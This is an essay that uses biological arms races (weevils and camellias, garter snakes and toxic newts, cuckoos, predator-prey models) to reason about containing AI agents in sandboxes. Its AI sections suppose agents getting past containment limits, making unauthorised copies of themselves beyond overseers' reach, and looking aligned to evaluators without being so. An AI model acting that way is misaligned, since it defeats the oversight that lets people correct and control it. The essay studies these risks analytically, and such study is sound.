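# When containing a capable AI agent becomes an arms race, and when it settles

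## Arms races, their endings, and the containment of AI agents

An evolutionary arms race is a contest between two lineages, such as a predator and its prey or a parasite and its host, in which each side's improvement puts pressure on the other to improve. Some escalate for a long time and then settle, some cycle, and some stop because one lineage dies out. Since the 1970s, biologists have been working out which conditions lead to each result.

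People who run capable AI agents may be entering the same kind of contest. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, rather than only replying with text. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or affect, whatever its goals. If agents get better at getting past the limits and engineers respond with stricter ones, someone has to judge whether the stricter limits will ever be enough. Biology can suggest conditions to look for, but it cannot settle that question on its own.

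### Two lineages under selection at once

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit those differences. A species adapting to a cold climate, for example, may evolve thicker fur until extra thickness no longer helps it leave more offspring. The process then stops, because the climate does not get colder in response. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, compare this older picture of evolution to climbing a hill, where the climb slows to a halt near the top and resumes only when conditions change. But when a species adapts to another species, that part of its environment evolves too. Biologists call the evolution of two lineages in response to each other coevolution.

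The camellia weevil is a beetle that attacks the seeds of the Japanese camellia, an evergreen tree. The female uses her very long snout, the rostrum, to drill through the woody wall of the fruit and lay an egg in a seed. *Natural selection drives the fine-scale divergence of a coevolutionary arms race* reports that drilling succeeds more often when the rostrum is longer and less often when the wall is thicker. Trees with thicker fruit walls therefore lose fewer seeds and leave more offspring, so walls thicken over the generations. Thick walls stop weevils with short rostra, but weevils with longer ones still lay their eggs, so the average rostrum lengthens too. This reverses part of the trees' gain and favours even thicker walls.

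To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only the difference between the two lengths matters. If rostra and walls both grow by two millimetres, weevils get through just as often as before, so neither species is better off even though both have changed a good deal.

The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the thousands of generations this would have taken. *Approximate Bayesian estimation of coevolutionary arms races* treats the pair as a textbook case, mainly because both traits are extraordinarily exaggerated and vary together across the species' shared range. Field studies, experiments and genetic work also support coevolution, making it the most likely explanation.

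### The definition of 1979 and the four endings

In 1979 the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs gave the idea its standard form in *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in one lineage may change the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be an "unstable runaway escalation", which they called an arms race. Both sides must evolve in response to each other, so a tree that thickened its fruit wall against frost would not be in an arms race with frost. Nor would a weevil be in one with a tree that never responded, however long the weevil's rostrum grew.

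Dawkins and Krebs also distinguished symmetric arms races, such as rivalry among males of one species, from asymmetric ones, in which the two sides have different tasks. Their example of an asymmetric race is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise the chick. Hosts are remarkably good at detecting cuckoo eggs but remarkably bad at detecting cuckoo nestlings, and Dawkins and Krebs hoped the arms race concept would help to explain why. Containment is also asymmetric, and the cuckoo example shows that a defender can be excellent at detecting one stage of an attack and very poor at detecting the next. One side may also have a built-in advantage. Under the life-dinner principle, for example, prey are under stronger selection than predators because prey that lose the race die, while predators that lose only miss a meal.

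They listed four ways in which an arms race can end:

- One lineage drives the other extinct.
- One lineage reaches its own optimum, the point past which further change would cost it more than it gained, and by doing so keeps the other from reaching one.
- Both reach a local optimum together, so that neither gains from any small change. Dawkins and Krebs gave flowers and bees as the example.
- The race has no resting point, and the two lineages cycle continuously.

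The third ending is an equilibrium, in which the conflict continues but escalation, the sustained increase in both attack and defence, stops. *Coevolution in a One Predator–Two Prey System* summarises theory in which arms races between predators and prey lead either to cycles or to an equilibrium with higher trait values than before. A camellia at equilibrium with its weevil would still grow a thick wall, spend resources on it every season, and lose seeds.

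Cycling can follow when extreme traits become too burdensome to maintain. Escalation then gives way to de-escalation, and later perhaps to escalation again. Brockhurst and colleagues concede that biologists have documented de-escalation less well than escalation. Their possible examples include some populations of poisonous newts and the garter snakes that eat them, where the newts' toxin and the snakes' resistance no longer match.

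Not every contest between enemies escalates. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes coevolution in which the opponents kept moving to new kinds of behaviour without escalating, and the behaviour became more intelligent as they did. The popular picture of ever sharper swords and ever thicker shields comes from Dawkins and Krebs, who did not mean to suggest that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

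It is also hard to tell from the score how a race is going. In *MatrixWorld*, a paper on software for pursuit-and-evasion games between learning agents, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) draw on the 1979 work to point out that predators may catch no more prey as the race goes on, because the prey are improving too. They conclude that asking whether an arms race is progressing means asking which of the four endings it is heading for.

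### The Red Queen

Six years before Dawkins and Krebs, the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen had arrived at a related idea from fossils. He plotted how many members of a group of organisms survived to each age, on a logarithmic scale, and the plots came out as roughly straight lines. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes the pattern as

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

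where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) the number left after time t, and λ the chance of extinction per unit of time. Half of the species have gone after a time of ln 2/λ. If λ were 0.1 per million years, that would be about seven million years, and half of the survivors would go in the seven million after that. Because λ stays constant, a species that has already lasted a long time is no safer than a new one.

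This is odd if evolution makes species better adapted. Van Valen argued that each species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also adapting. A gain for one is a loss for others, and over time the gains and losses roughly cancel. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Most biologists now use a version in which species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their average fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) stays the same relative to those enemies. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that Van Valen allowed for progress, but thought that other changes keep offsetting it.

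The fossil law itself is still disputed. Brockhurst and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned the evidence for it, and Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) argue that the Red Queen applies only in a few unusual circumstances. Solé is more favourable, and cites a proposal that interactions between species dominate evolution over short periods while climate and geology matter more over long ones. The dispute has little effect on the comparison with AI, because containment is a short contest between two parties, and the evidence on such contests comes from living hosts and parasites, many of them in laboratories, not from fossils.

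The name can mislead, though, because its meaning varies. Brockhurst and colleagues apply it to three forms of coevolution, including arms races. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review of bacteria and the viruses that infect them, contrasts "Red Queen dynamics" with arms races and uses the phrase only for fluctuating selection, in which the types of attack and defence that succeed keep changing, with no lasting rise in overall strength.

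### What it means to contain an AI agent

The basic tool of containment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can use. Older discussions of AI often call it a box. The idea predates AI agents by decades. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes a definition from 2000 in which an untrusted application runs with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. The standard example then was a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page.

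An agent doesn't fit that definition well, because much of its usefulness comes from the access that a sandbox takes away. An agent that repairs software has to read and change files, and one that books travel has to reach the internet. Its sandbox therefore has deliberate openings, and people have to decide which permissions a task needs, watch how the agent uses them, fix weaknesses and stop the agent when something goes wrong. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that developers were combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, to limit the damage if one failed.

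Containment differs from alignment, which means making the agent want the right things. It is part of AI control, the set of measures meant to keep an AI system's actions safe even if the system is working against its overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflects this distinction by covering control and the building of trustworthy systems in separate chapters. Even a perfectly contained agent could still sabotage the work it has permission to do. A sandbox would be unnecessary if the agent were perfectly aligned, but developers cannot be sure of either alignment or containment, so they pursue both.

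### Defender and attacker

In both settings, the defender keeps something out or in, and the attacker tries to get past the defender. The camellia, for example, defends against the weevil. In containment, the defender is the team that maintains the limits, together with its software, and the attacker is the contained agent. "Attacker" doesn't imply malice in either setting. An agent is an attacker even if it crosses a limit only because that is the shortest way to finish its task.

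The four endings carry over roughly as follows.

| Ending | Camellia and weevil | Containment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | The weevil dies out, or the tree does and the weevil with it | Overseers withdraw the agent for good, or lose control of it for good |
| One side's optimum | One species reaches its best trait value and the other cannot | The limits hold at a cost the team can bear, or the agent gets past every limit the team can afford |
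| Equilibrium | Walls and rostra stay long and stop changing | Breaches continue at a steady rate, and neither side gains by changing |
| Cycling | Walls and rostra rise and fall | Old limits, and old ways past them, go out of use and return |

An outcome is stable when the attacker's success rate stops changing, even if both sides keep adapting. A containment team could therefore repair weaknesses every week for years and be no safer at the end. The number of repairs would measure the team's effort, just as the thickness of the fruit wall does for the camellia.

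Containing an AI agent differs from a biological arms race in that the defenders can plan ahead, the agent's overseers may change it, and a single breach may be irreversible.

*Transition Processes in Technological Systems* contrasts biology, where variation arises at random, with technology, where engineers make changes on purpose. A camellia does not thicken its wall in anticipation of future weevils, but a containment team can study an attack that has not yet happened and block it in advance. A capable agent can plan too, so foresight helps the defender only to the extent that the defender has more of it. The agent also need not wait for generations to pass. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three mechanisms in a theoretical model and finds natural selection the slowest. Inheriting learned improvements is faster, and letting the agent direct its own improvement is faster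 still, provided that learning is effective enough.

People decide which AI systems to train, copy and deploy, a power that has no parallel in the wild but resembles a farmer's control over breeding. An essay published by Human Progress points out that control over reproduction distinguishes domesticated animals from feral ones. Breeders have used that control to make dogs safer to live with. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that the same will work for AI. Their paper *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open environments do the selecting and control erodes. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they worry that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits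 that enable escape from it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstate how close AI is to such evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans penalising unwanted systems by reducing the number of copies those systems leave. The penalty may favour systems that are aligned, but also those that only look aligned to the evaluators or that copy themselves through channels humans do not control. Retraining could therefore remove the attacker's motive or select for a more capable attacker.

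A weevil that gets through the wall destroys one seed, and the tree has others. Many sandbox breaches will also be recoverable, because the team can notice the breach, restore the system and repair the gap, but some may not be. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some existing definitions of loss of control include failures that already occur in current systems, while others focus on situations with no clear path back to control. An agent that had copied itself to machines beyond its overseers' reach would come close to the stricter definition, and Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems made unauthorised copies of themselves. Where one failure can be irreversible, containment may be unsafe even if the breach rate is low and stable.

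To judge a containment scheme, one can first ask whether each side is really adapting to the other, because otherwise there is no arms race. If they are, the next questions are which side is under more pressure, which changes faster, and whether success depends on having more of something or on matching the opponent's particular type. After those come the downsides of further escalation, which defences an attacker would find hardest to adapt to, and whether people can live with the breach rate at which the contest settles. The answers must fit the record of how AI agents have adapted to containment so far, including the failures of 2026, before they are much use in assessing proposals to isolate agents or to monitor, halt and retrain them.

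## Check that each side is adapting to the other

Two species can be enemies for thousands of generations without an arms race. A snake may eat newts every week, but if it can eat the most poisonous newt as safely as the mildest, extra poison saves no newt's life, so natural selection does not favour it. Escalation needs reciprocal selection, which means that differences among the newts and differences among the snakes must each affect how both species fare.

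Even selection in both directions does not guarantee that both sides adapt. A species under strong pressure can still fail to respond, because the useful variation does not exist or because offspring do not inherit it.

### Newts, garter snakes and tetrodotoxin

According to *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance*, the newts and garter snakes of western North America are perhaps the best-understood case of coevolution at the molecular level in wild populations. The newts, of the genus *Taricha*, have skin containing tetrodotoxin, the poison also found in pufferfish. Nerve and muscle cells send signals by letting in sodium through channels, proteins with a pore that opens when the voltage across the cell's surface changes. Tetrodotoxin plugs the pore and stops the signal, so the animal can no longer move or breathe. Some newts carry up to 14 milligrams of the poison, enough to kill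 10 to 20 people.

The common garter snake sometimes eats these newts, along with other amphibians. In some places it can swallow one without lasting harm, because a few changes near the pore of its muscle sodium channel keep the toxin from binding tightly. Snakes that live where newts are absent or harmless don't have this resistance.

Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability during arms race*, measured how well the changes protect the snake channel from the toxin. They produced three versions of the channel in frog eggs and found the concentration of toxin that blocked half the channels of each kind. For the ancestral version, it was 50 nanomolar. One substitution (a swap of one amino acid for another) raised it only to 65 nanomolar. The version common in the most resistant Californian snakes has four substitutions,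 and its concentration was 13,000 nanomolar, 260 times that of the ancestral version.

Resistance on that scale seems to slow the snakes down. The same team found that, among 77 newborns from California, those with two copies of the four-substitution version of the channel crawled more slowly than those with two copies of the ancestral one. It found no difference among 95 newborns from the Pacific Northwest, where the resistant versions have fewer substitutions. Earlier work in the Northwest had found that more resistant snakes crawled more slowly, so the channel may not be the only reason resistant snakes are slower.

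del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, traced the cost through the muscle itself. They studied two species of garter snake that had evolved resistance independently. Each resistant channel passed less current than the ancestral one, by 29 per cent in one species and 54 per cent in the other, and the resistant muscles twitched with about a third and a fifth of the normal force. The two teams disagree about part of the mechanism. Hague and colleagues found that the four-substitution channel needs a larger change in voltage to open, whereas del Carlo and colleagues, who put the mutations into a rat channel, found no such shift. Neither team showed that slower snakes leave fewer offspring, though it is plausible, since garter snakes have to escape birds and mammals.

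### The survey of 28 localities

In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared the two species at 28 localities spanning more than 2,000 kilometres between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and combined the results with existing tests of 2,449 snakes, in which researchers had timed each snake on a track before and after injecting it with a known dose of tetrodotoxin. For each locality, Hanifin and colleagues calculated the doses that would cut an average adult female snake's speed to 85, 50 and 15 per cent of normal, then multiplied them by 40 because a snake has to swallow 40 times the injected dose to suffer the same effect.

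The percentages predict which animal survives. A snake that keeps more than 85 per cent of its speed is effectively unharmed, and the newt dies. A snake that keeps less than 15 per cent is paralysed or dead, and the newt escapes. Between these thresholds, the result depends on how toxic the newt is and how resistant the snake is, so reciprocal selection is possible. If the local newts all fall outside this middle range, the locality is mismatched.

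Hanifin and colleagues also put a number on the gap:

d = (x − y)/√2

Here x is the logarithm of the swallowed dose that would halve the speed of an average local snake, and y is the logarithm of the amount of toxin in an average local newt. Both amounts include a tiny added constant so that the calculation works for newts without toxin. When eating an average newt would halve an average snake's speed, d is zero. The middle range ends at about d = 0.6, where the halving dose is roughly seven times what an average newt carries.

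Ten of the 28 localities were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. Hanifin and colleagues found no locality where the newts were too toxic for every local snake.

| Localities | Newts | Snakes | Likely history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 mismatched | Little or no toxin | Low resistance, close to the ancestral level | Never entered the race |
| 4 mismatched | Moderately to highly toxic | The most resistant known | Raced, then the snakes escaped |
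| 4 nearly mismatched | Only the most toxic newts slow a snake, and only slightly | Fairly low resistance | Entering the race, or cycling |
| 14 others | From slightly to extremely toxic | Resistance roughly in step | Reciprocal selection possible |

In the six at the top, newts and snakes are enemies but aren't in an arms race. The newts average at most about 0.002 milligrams of toxin, but halving a local snake's speed would take 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams. Garter snakes had this much resistance before they met toxic newts, so the snakes have nothing to adapt to. A newt with slightly more toxin than its neighbours also gains nothing.

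Trait levels alone don't show any of this. Toxin and resistance rise together across all 28 localities, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean that both put the localities in exactly the same order), but that doesn't establish that the two species are racing everywhere. High levels of both traits don't show that a race is still going on, either. At Benton in Oregon, extremely toxic newts live with snakes that they can still harm. At Omo in California, toxin and resistance are also high, but the newts no longer affect the snakes.

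The method is better at ruling out a race than at establishing one. If no local newt can harm any local snake, their weapons cannot be driving either species to change. An overlap shows only that selection could be acting, and other enemies or the traits' own disadvantages may cancel it. The mismatches are also uncertain, because sample sizes ranged from two to 57 newts per locality, and a sample of two could easily miss a rare, very toxic individual.

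### How one large step ends the pressure

The size of an improvement matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newts at one locality carry between 1 and 3 milligrams of toxin, and that 2 milligrams halves a snake's speed. If a slightly more resistant snake appears, which needs 2.2 milligrams to be slowed by half, its descendants spread, but the most toxic newts still survive more often than the least toxic. The newts therefore become more toxic, and the race continues.

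Now suppose the halving dose jumps to 200 milligrams. By the sevenfold rule, a newt would need nearly 30 milligrams to slow such a snake noticeably, about ten times as much as the most toxic newt there has. Once these snakes have taken over, a newt with 3 milligrams dies just as surely as one with 1 milligram, and so would a newt with 6. Small increases in toxin could eventually restore the newts' defence, but selection does not favour them because they bring no benefit until then. The snakes stop evolving more resistance too, because none of the local newts can harm them. Hanifin and colleagues describe the process as suspended, since a mutation or newcomers could start it again.

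They think this happened at the four Californian localities, once or possibly twice. They also considered whether the newts there had reached the highest toxicity their bodies allow, but the newts at Benton are more toxic.

The size of the decisive step is less clear. Hanifin and colleagues attributed the extreme resistance at one locality, Willow Creek, to a single amino acid. The later work on the channel identified four substitutions in the most resistant Californian version, which arose in stages, and the first added very little resistance by itself. Hague and colleagues did not test the other three separately, so one of them may account for most of the resistance, or it may depend on a combination of them. Either way, the snakes gained a great deal of resistance from very few changes to one gene.

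The newts probably had no such shortcut. Biologists have not found the genes behind their toxin, but making a similar poison, saxitoxin, involves as many as 26 genes. Newts may not even make all of the toxin themselves, and *The skin microbiome facilitates adaptive tetrodotoxin production in poisonous newts* links it to bacteria on their skin. A newt also has to resist its own poison. *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts* describes today's extreme toxicity as building on a milder form that arose about 30 million years ago and already required some resistance.

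Escapes like this one may be uncommon elsewhere. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* points out that this race involves one toxin and a few channels, whereas most traits that matter between enemies depend on many genes. Such traits are more likely to change by small amounts, which the other side can keep up with.

After an escape, toxin and resistance could both decline. If toxin no longer saves newts and is a burden to make, newts with less of it will leave more offspring. As the newts become less toxic, the snakes need less resistance, and the faster snakes with ancestral channels gain the advantage. Eventually toxin might start to work again, and the race could restart. Hanifin and colleagues considered this plausible but found no sign of it. If toxin and resistance were declining, some mismatched localities should have had intermediate levels of both, and none did. This is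 evidence against de-escalation in these newts and snakes, but it isn't decisive, because ten mismatched localities are a small sample and a quick decline would be easy to miss.

### Do the newts respond to the snakes?

The snakes have clearly adapted to the newts, but the evidence that the newts have adapted to the snakes is weaker, and a later study weakened it further. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) sampled 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine sites along 611 kilometres of the Washington and Oregon coast. Toxin and resistance overlapped at every site, so by the 2008 method reciprocal selection was possible at all nine.

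The team then checked whether interbreeding could explain the pattern. Neighbouring populations interbreed more than distant ones, so they tend to be alike in many ways unrelated to their enemies. The team compared populations at many points in the genome, most of which should have no connection with toxin or resistance. If toxicity simply followed these general genetic differences, the snakes might have had little influence on it.

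Newt toxin accounted for about half of the variation in snake resistance, and was the only factor that survived the team's statistical selection. Resistance also departed from the snakes' general genetic pattern. Along the coast, the midpoint of the transition in resistance was 310 kilometres from the midpoint of the genetic transition, while the corresponding distance for newt toxin was only 19 kilometres. General genetic differences accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation in newt toxin, and snake resistance explained essentially none of the rest.

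So toxin and resistance can match closely even if most of the adapting is on one side. Newt toxicity may vary along this coast largely because of how newts have spread and interbred, with the snakes adapting to whatever toxicity they met. But the study covered only nine sites, and genes, climate and toxin all change from north to south, so their effects are hard to separate. Hague and colleagues still attribute the extreme levels in central Oregon to the arms race, and suggest that interbreeding then spreads toxicity outwards from such places.

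The 2020 study weakens the history that Hanifin and colleagues inferred, in which newt toxicity and snake resistance drove each other up until the snakes escaped. That history may be true of a few places but not of the whole coast. The study does not undermine the Californian escapes, because it included no sites in California and because a mismatch depends on how much the newts' toxin affects the snakes now, regardless of what made the newts toxic.

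### Abrams's objection to the analogy

In 1986 the ecologist Peter Abrams challenged the arms race analogy, which implies that predators will evolve to catch prey better when prey become harder to catch. He argued that mathematical models do not support this as a general rule.

In a simplified version of the reasoning, a predator lives on one kind of prey. Each predator catches a × v × N prey in a season, where a is its hunting skill, v is how easy the prey are to catch and N is the number of prey. Suppose predators need ten catches each to keep their numbers steady. If the prey evolve better defences and v halves, each predator catches only five. Predators die off, so the prey multiply, and when N has doubled, each surviving predator is back to ten catches. A predator with 10 per cent more skill than the others would now catch eleven, the same as before the prey improved. The better defence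 has left fewer predators, but in the long run it has not made hunting skill more valuable.

By contrast, prey do respond when predators become more skilful. Better hunting keeps prey scarcer, so fewer die from crowding and hunger and a larger share of deaths comes from predators, which makes escaping more important. Both results assume that both populations settle at steady sizes. In models where the populations keep rising and falling, predators often do evolve better hunting in response to better defence.

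*Evolutionary dynamics of predator prey systems* (Marrow, Dieckmann and Law, 1996) reads Abrams as saying that an arms race is only one possibility, since one species may keep evolving while the other stays constant. The paper models the evolution of body size in a predator and its prey, with a new type replacing the old one if it can increase in number while still rare. In some versions of the model, both species reached a resting point. In others, each kept driving the other to change in an endless cycle.

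Abrams's objection barely weakens Dawkins and Krebs's definition, which already made escalation conditional on both sides responding, but it does mean we can't assume that they will. Field evidence gives his caution some support. *Defence mitigation by predators of chemically defended prey*, a review of predators that eat poisonous animals, found little evidence in most cases that the predators had coevolved with their prey. *Preying dangerously*, a study of lizards that eat black widow spiders, likewise concluded that researchers have rarely shown such relationships to be coevolutionary.

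The garter snakes are an exception. Newts are only part of their diet, so a shortage of edible newts need not reduce the number of snakes in the way the model requires. A toxic newt can also kill the snake that eats it, which puts the snake under much stronger pressure to adapt than a missed meal would. Abrams's objection still holds in one respect. A better defence leads the attacker to improve only if it makes improvement more worthwhile for the attacker, and that has to be checked case by case.

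### Questions for a containment scheme

For an AI containment scheme, the check has to cover both directions. The first is whether anyone notices when the agent gets past a limit, and whether the defence changes as a result. If nobody notices, even many successes by the agent put no pressure on the defenders. The second is whether a change in the defence leads to a change in the agent or its successors, through retraining, people's choice of which versions to keep, or what the agent learns as it works. If it doesn't, a fixed limit that works may go on working. If the agent adapts and the defence does not, there is no arms race either, but the defenders are in a much worse position. The gap between the two sides also matters, because a team whose agent is far ahead could tighten its limits a little every month without containing it any better. If defence and agent seem to be improving in step,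 it is still necessary to check whether each is responding to the other or both would have improved anyway.

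## Compare the pressure and the speed on each side

Two lineages can adapt to each other at very different rates. Natural selection may be stronger on one side because failure harms it more or because it meets its opponent more often. One side may also breed faster or produce more useful variation. Any of these differences can put a lineage ahead in an arms race. Depending on the model, it then either stays ahead by a fixed margin or pulls away until the other side can no longer respond.

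### Lives, dinners and rare enemies

The life-dinner principle predicts that prey should end up ahead of predators, because prey risk their lives and predators risk only a meal. Dawkins and Krebs accepted that a fox would starve if it kept missing rabbits, but thought it might breed first.

The principle can also favour the attacker, as it does when the website Frozen Evolution applies it to parasites. A parasite that cannot overcome its host dies, while an infected host can usually still reproduce, though less.

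In 1982 Dawkins described a second effect, the rare-enemy principle. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits die of other causes without a fox ever chasing them, so running speed makes little difference to how many offspring they leave. But every fox has to catch rabbits. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so the two principles tend to favor opposite sides. Biologists had noticed this contradiction, but McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) found no earlier formal model of an arms race that included both principles, and built two in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*.

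### When selection is stronger on the prey

Their first model covers one species of predator and one of prey. Both populations stay the same size, because each death makes room for one young animal, and an animal's expected number of offspring is proportional to how long it lives. The model has these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Nx, Ny | Number of prey and number of predators |
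| a | Attacks that each predator makes per unit of time |
| p | Share of attacks that end in a kill |
| μx, μy | Death rates of prey and predators from causes unrelated to the hunt |
| b | How sensitive predators are to starvation |

Predators make a × p × Ny kills per unit of time between them. Spread over Nx prey, that adds apNy/Nx to each prey animal's death rate, and the average lifespan is one divided by the total rate:

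Wx = 1/(μx + apNy/Nx)

A predator gets ap meals per unit of time. McLean and colleagues assume that its risk of starving is b/ap, so a predator that catches half as much is twice as likely to starve:

Wy = 1/(μy + b/ap)

They measure the strength of selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p, downwards for the prey and upwards for the predators. This gives

Sx = aNy/(μxNx + apNy) for the prey, and

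Sy = b/(bp + μyap²) for the predators.

Selection is stronger on the prey when Sx is larger than Sy, which simplifies to

b < (ap)² × (Ny/Nx) × (μy/μx)

The left-hand side represents the life-dinner principle. If b is low, a predator can miss many meals before it dies, so the prey are more likely to be under the greater pressure. But this requires b to be below a threshold, which falls when predators are few, when they catch little, and when prey mostly die of other causes.

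Suppose that each predator attacks once per unit of time (a = 1), half the attacks succeed (p = 0.5), both background death rates are 1, and there are ten prey for every predator. The threshold is then 0.5² × 0.1 × 1 = 0.025. If b is 0.1, it is above the threshold, so the predators are under more pressure. Selection is 0.1/1.05, or about 0.095, on the prey and 0.1/0.30, or about 0.33, on the predators. A prey animal that cuts the predators' success rate against it by one percentage point therefore lives about 0.1 per cent longer, while a predator that raises its own success rate by one point lives about 0.33 per cent longer. The predators are under 3.5 times as much pressure, even though a failed attack loses them only a meal and a successful one kills the prey.

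Changing the ratio of prey to predators can reverse this result, even if what each side loses in an encounter stays the same. The two pressures are equal at 2.5 prey per predator, but at one prey per predator, selection on the prey is 0.67, twice that on the predators.

In the special case where only the hunt kills either species, so both background death rates are zero, the two pressures always equal 1/p, however sensitive the predators are to starvation and however many prey there are. Prey lifespan is then inversely proportional to p and predator lifespan directly proportional to it, so a 1 per cent change in p changes both by about 1 per cent. The rare-enemy effect therefore depends on other causes of death, because predators put little pressure on the prey when they cause a small share of prey deaths.

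McLean and colleagues cite some support from food-web studies, which find that traits for catching food typically evolve much faster than traits for avoiding capture. This finding contradicts the life-dinner principle as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the rarity of predators is the reason.

The life-dinner principle is one possible explanation for the low success rates of many predators. Another is that predators often call off attacks to avoid injury, as in a model by Humphreys and Ruxton that McLean and colleagues discuss. Such predators would rarely succeed even if their prey were not ahead. McLean and colleagues also left some complications out of their own model. Hungry predators may attack more often, and many predators pick out the sick, the young and the old, which weakens the link between a healthy animal's speed and its chance of survival.

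### How the success rate can settle

The first model gives the pressure at one moment. To find out how the race turns out, McLean and colleagues gave both species a running speed. Speeds within each species follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins each encounter. If both species have the same average speed, half the attacks succeed.

Let d be the difference between the two average speeds. A small increase in average speed, on either side, changes the success rate by an amount proportional to exp(−d²/4). The effect is greatest when the species are equally fast and shrinks quickly as they move apart. When the predators are ahead, it works out as follows:

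| Predators' lead in average speed (d) | Attacks that succeed | Effect of a little extra speed, compared with d = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 78% |
| 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 11% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2% |

Once the predators are four units ahead, a slightly faster rabbit is almost as certain to die as a slow one. Survival depends on whether a fox happens to find the rabbit, so the pressure to get faster fades. The same loss of pressure kept the Californian newts behind after their snakes had outpaced them, although here it happens gradually.

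Because exp(−d²/4) is the same for both species, it cannot by itself explain why the gap should stop growing. The explanation is that a change in the success rate affects the two sides differently. As predators get better at catching prey, they starve less, so further improvement benefits them less. Selection on the prey weakens much less, because their death rate from other causes hasn't changed. At some success rate the two pressures may become equal.

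The condition from the first model gives a rough idea of where this happens. If both species respond equally to equal pressure, the success rate stops changing when

p = √(b × Nx/Ny × μx/μy)/a

With b = 0.1, a = 1, equal background death rates and five prey per predator, p settles at about 0.71. If p rises above that, selection on the prey becomes stronger and pushes it back down, and if p falls below, the predators gain again. With one prey per predator, p settles at about 0.32. With ten or more, the predators keep improving until p is close to 1 and almost every attack succeeds. These figures are approximate, because the full model also allows for how long each species lives. But in McLean and colleagues' numerical results, success also often settled at an intermediate value, and it came close to certain when prey greatly outnumbered predators.

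They found no matching case in which almost every attack failed. Predators that nearly always fail are starving, so even a tiny improvement is worth a lot to them. Prey that nearly always lose an encounter may be under little pressure if encounters are rare. In this model, an attacker that has to succeed to survive is therefore hard to shut out completely.

In the model, extra speed has no drawbacks, and nothing limits how fast an animal can become. McLean and colleagues followed Dawkins and Krebs, who had assumed that the drawbacks of adaptation would not affect which side was under stronger selection. Both species therefore keep getting faster at the same pace even after the success rate settles, and only the gap between their speeds stays constant. Real animals cannot keep getting faster forever, and the balance could shift if extra speed harms one side more than the other. The model also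 holds both populations at a fixed size, so predators that catch everything they chase never run out of prey.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

Cuckoos are an example from the wild of how much the frequency of attack matters. A female common cuckoo visits a nest while the hosts are laying, removes one of their eggs and lays one of her own in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and throws the other eggs out. A pair of reed warblers that accepts a cuckoo egg therefore loses its whole brood and spends about five weeks feeding a bird that grows to several times their size. If the loss from one failure were all that mattered, warblers should reject any egg that looks even slightly suspicious.

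They often don't, and Davies (1999) explains why with a calculation in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. The cuckoo's egg resembles the warblers' own, so a warbler that tries to remove it picks the wrong egg about 30 per cent of the time. Even when it picks the right one, it breaks half an egg of its own on average. The figures below show how many of its own eggs a warbler can expect to keep.

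| | Nest with a cuckoo egg | Nest without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts all eggs | 0 | 4 |
| Rejects the egg that looks wrong | 1.75 | 3.6 |

If q is the share of nests that cuckoos use, rejection pays when

1.75q + 3.6(1 − q) > 4(1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 19 per cent. Below that, hosts lose more eggs to false alarms in ordinary nests than they save in the nests that cuckoos have visited, so a defence against a disaster can do more harm than good if the disaster is rare enough.

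The warblers' behaviour roughly fits this. At the sites in the English fens that Davies and colleagues studied, cuckoos used 22 per cent of nests in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986, and the average across Britain was 6 per cent. When the researchers put model eggs that resembled the warblers' own into nests, the warblers rejected 3 per cent of them, compared with 19 per cent of real cuckoo eggs. When the researchers also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of the model eggs rose to 56 per cent. The warblers should have rejected every time if seeing a cuckoo always meant she had laid, but cuckoos sometimes visit only to inspect a nest, and nobody knows how warblers judge the odds.

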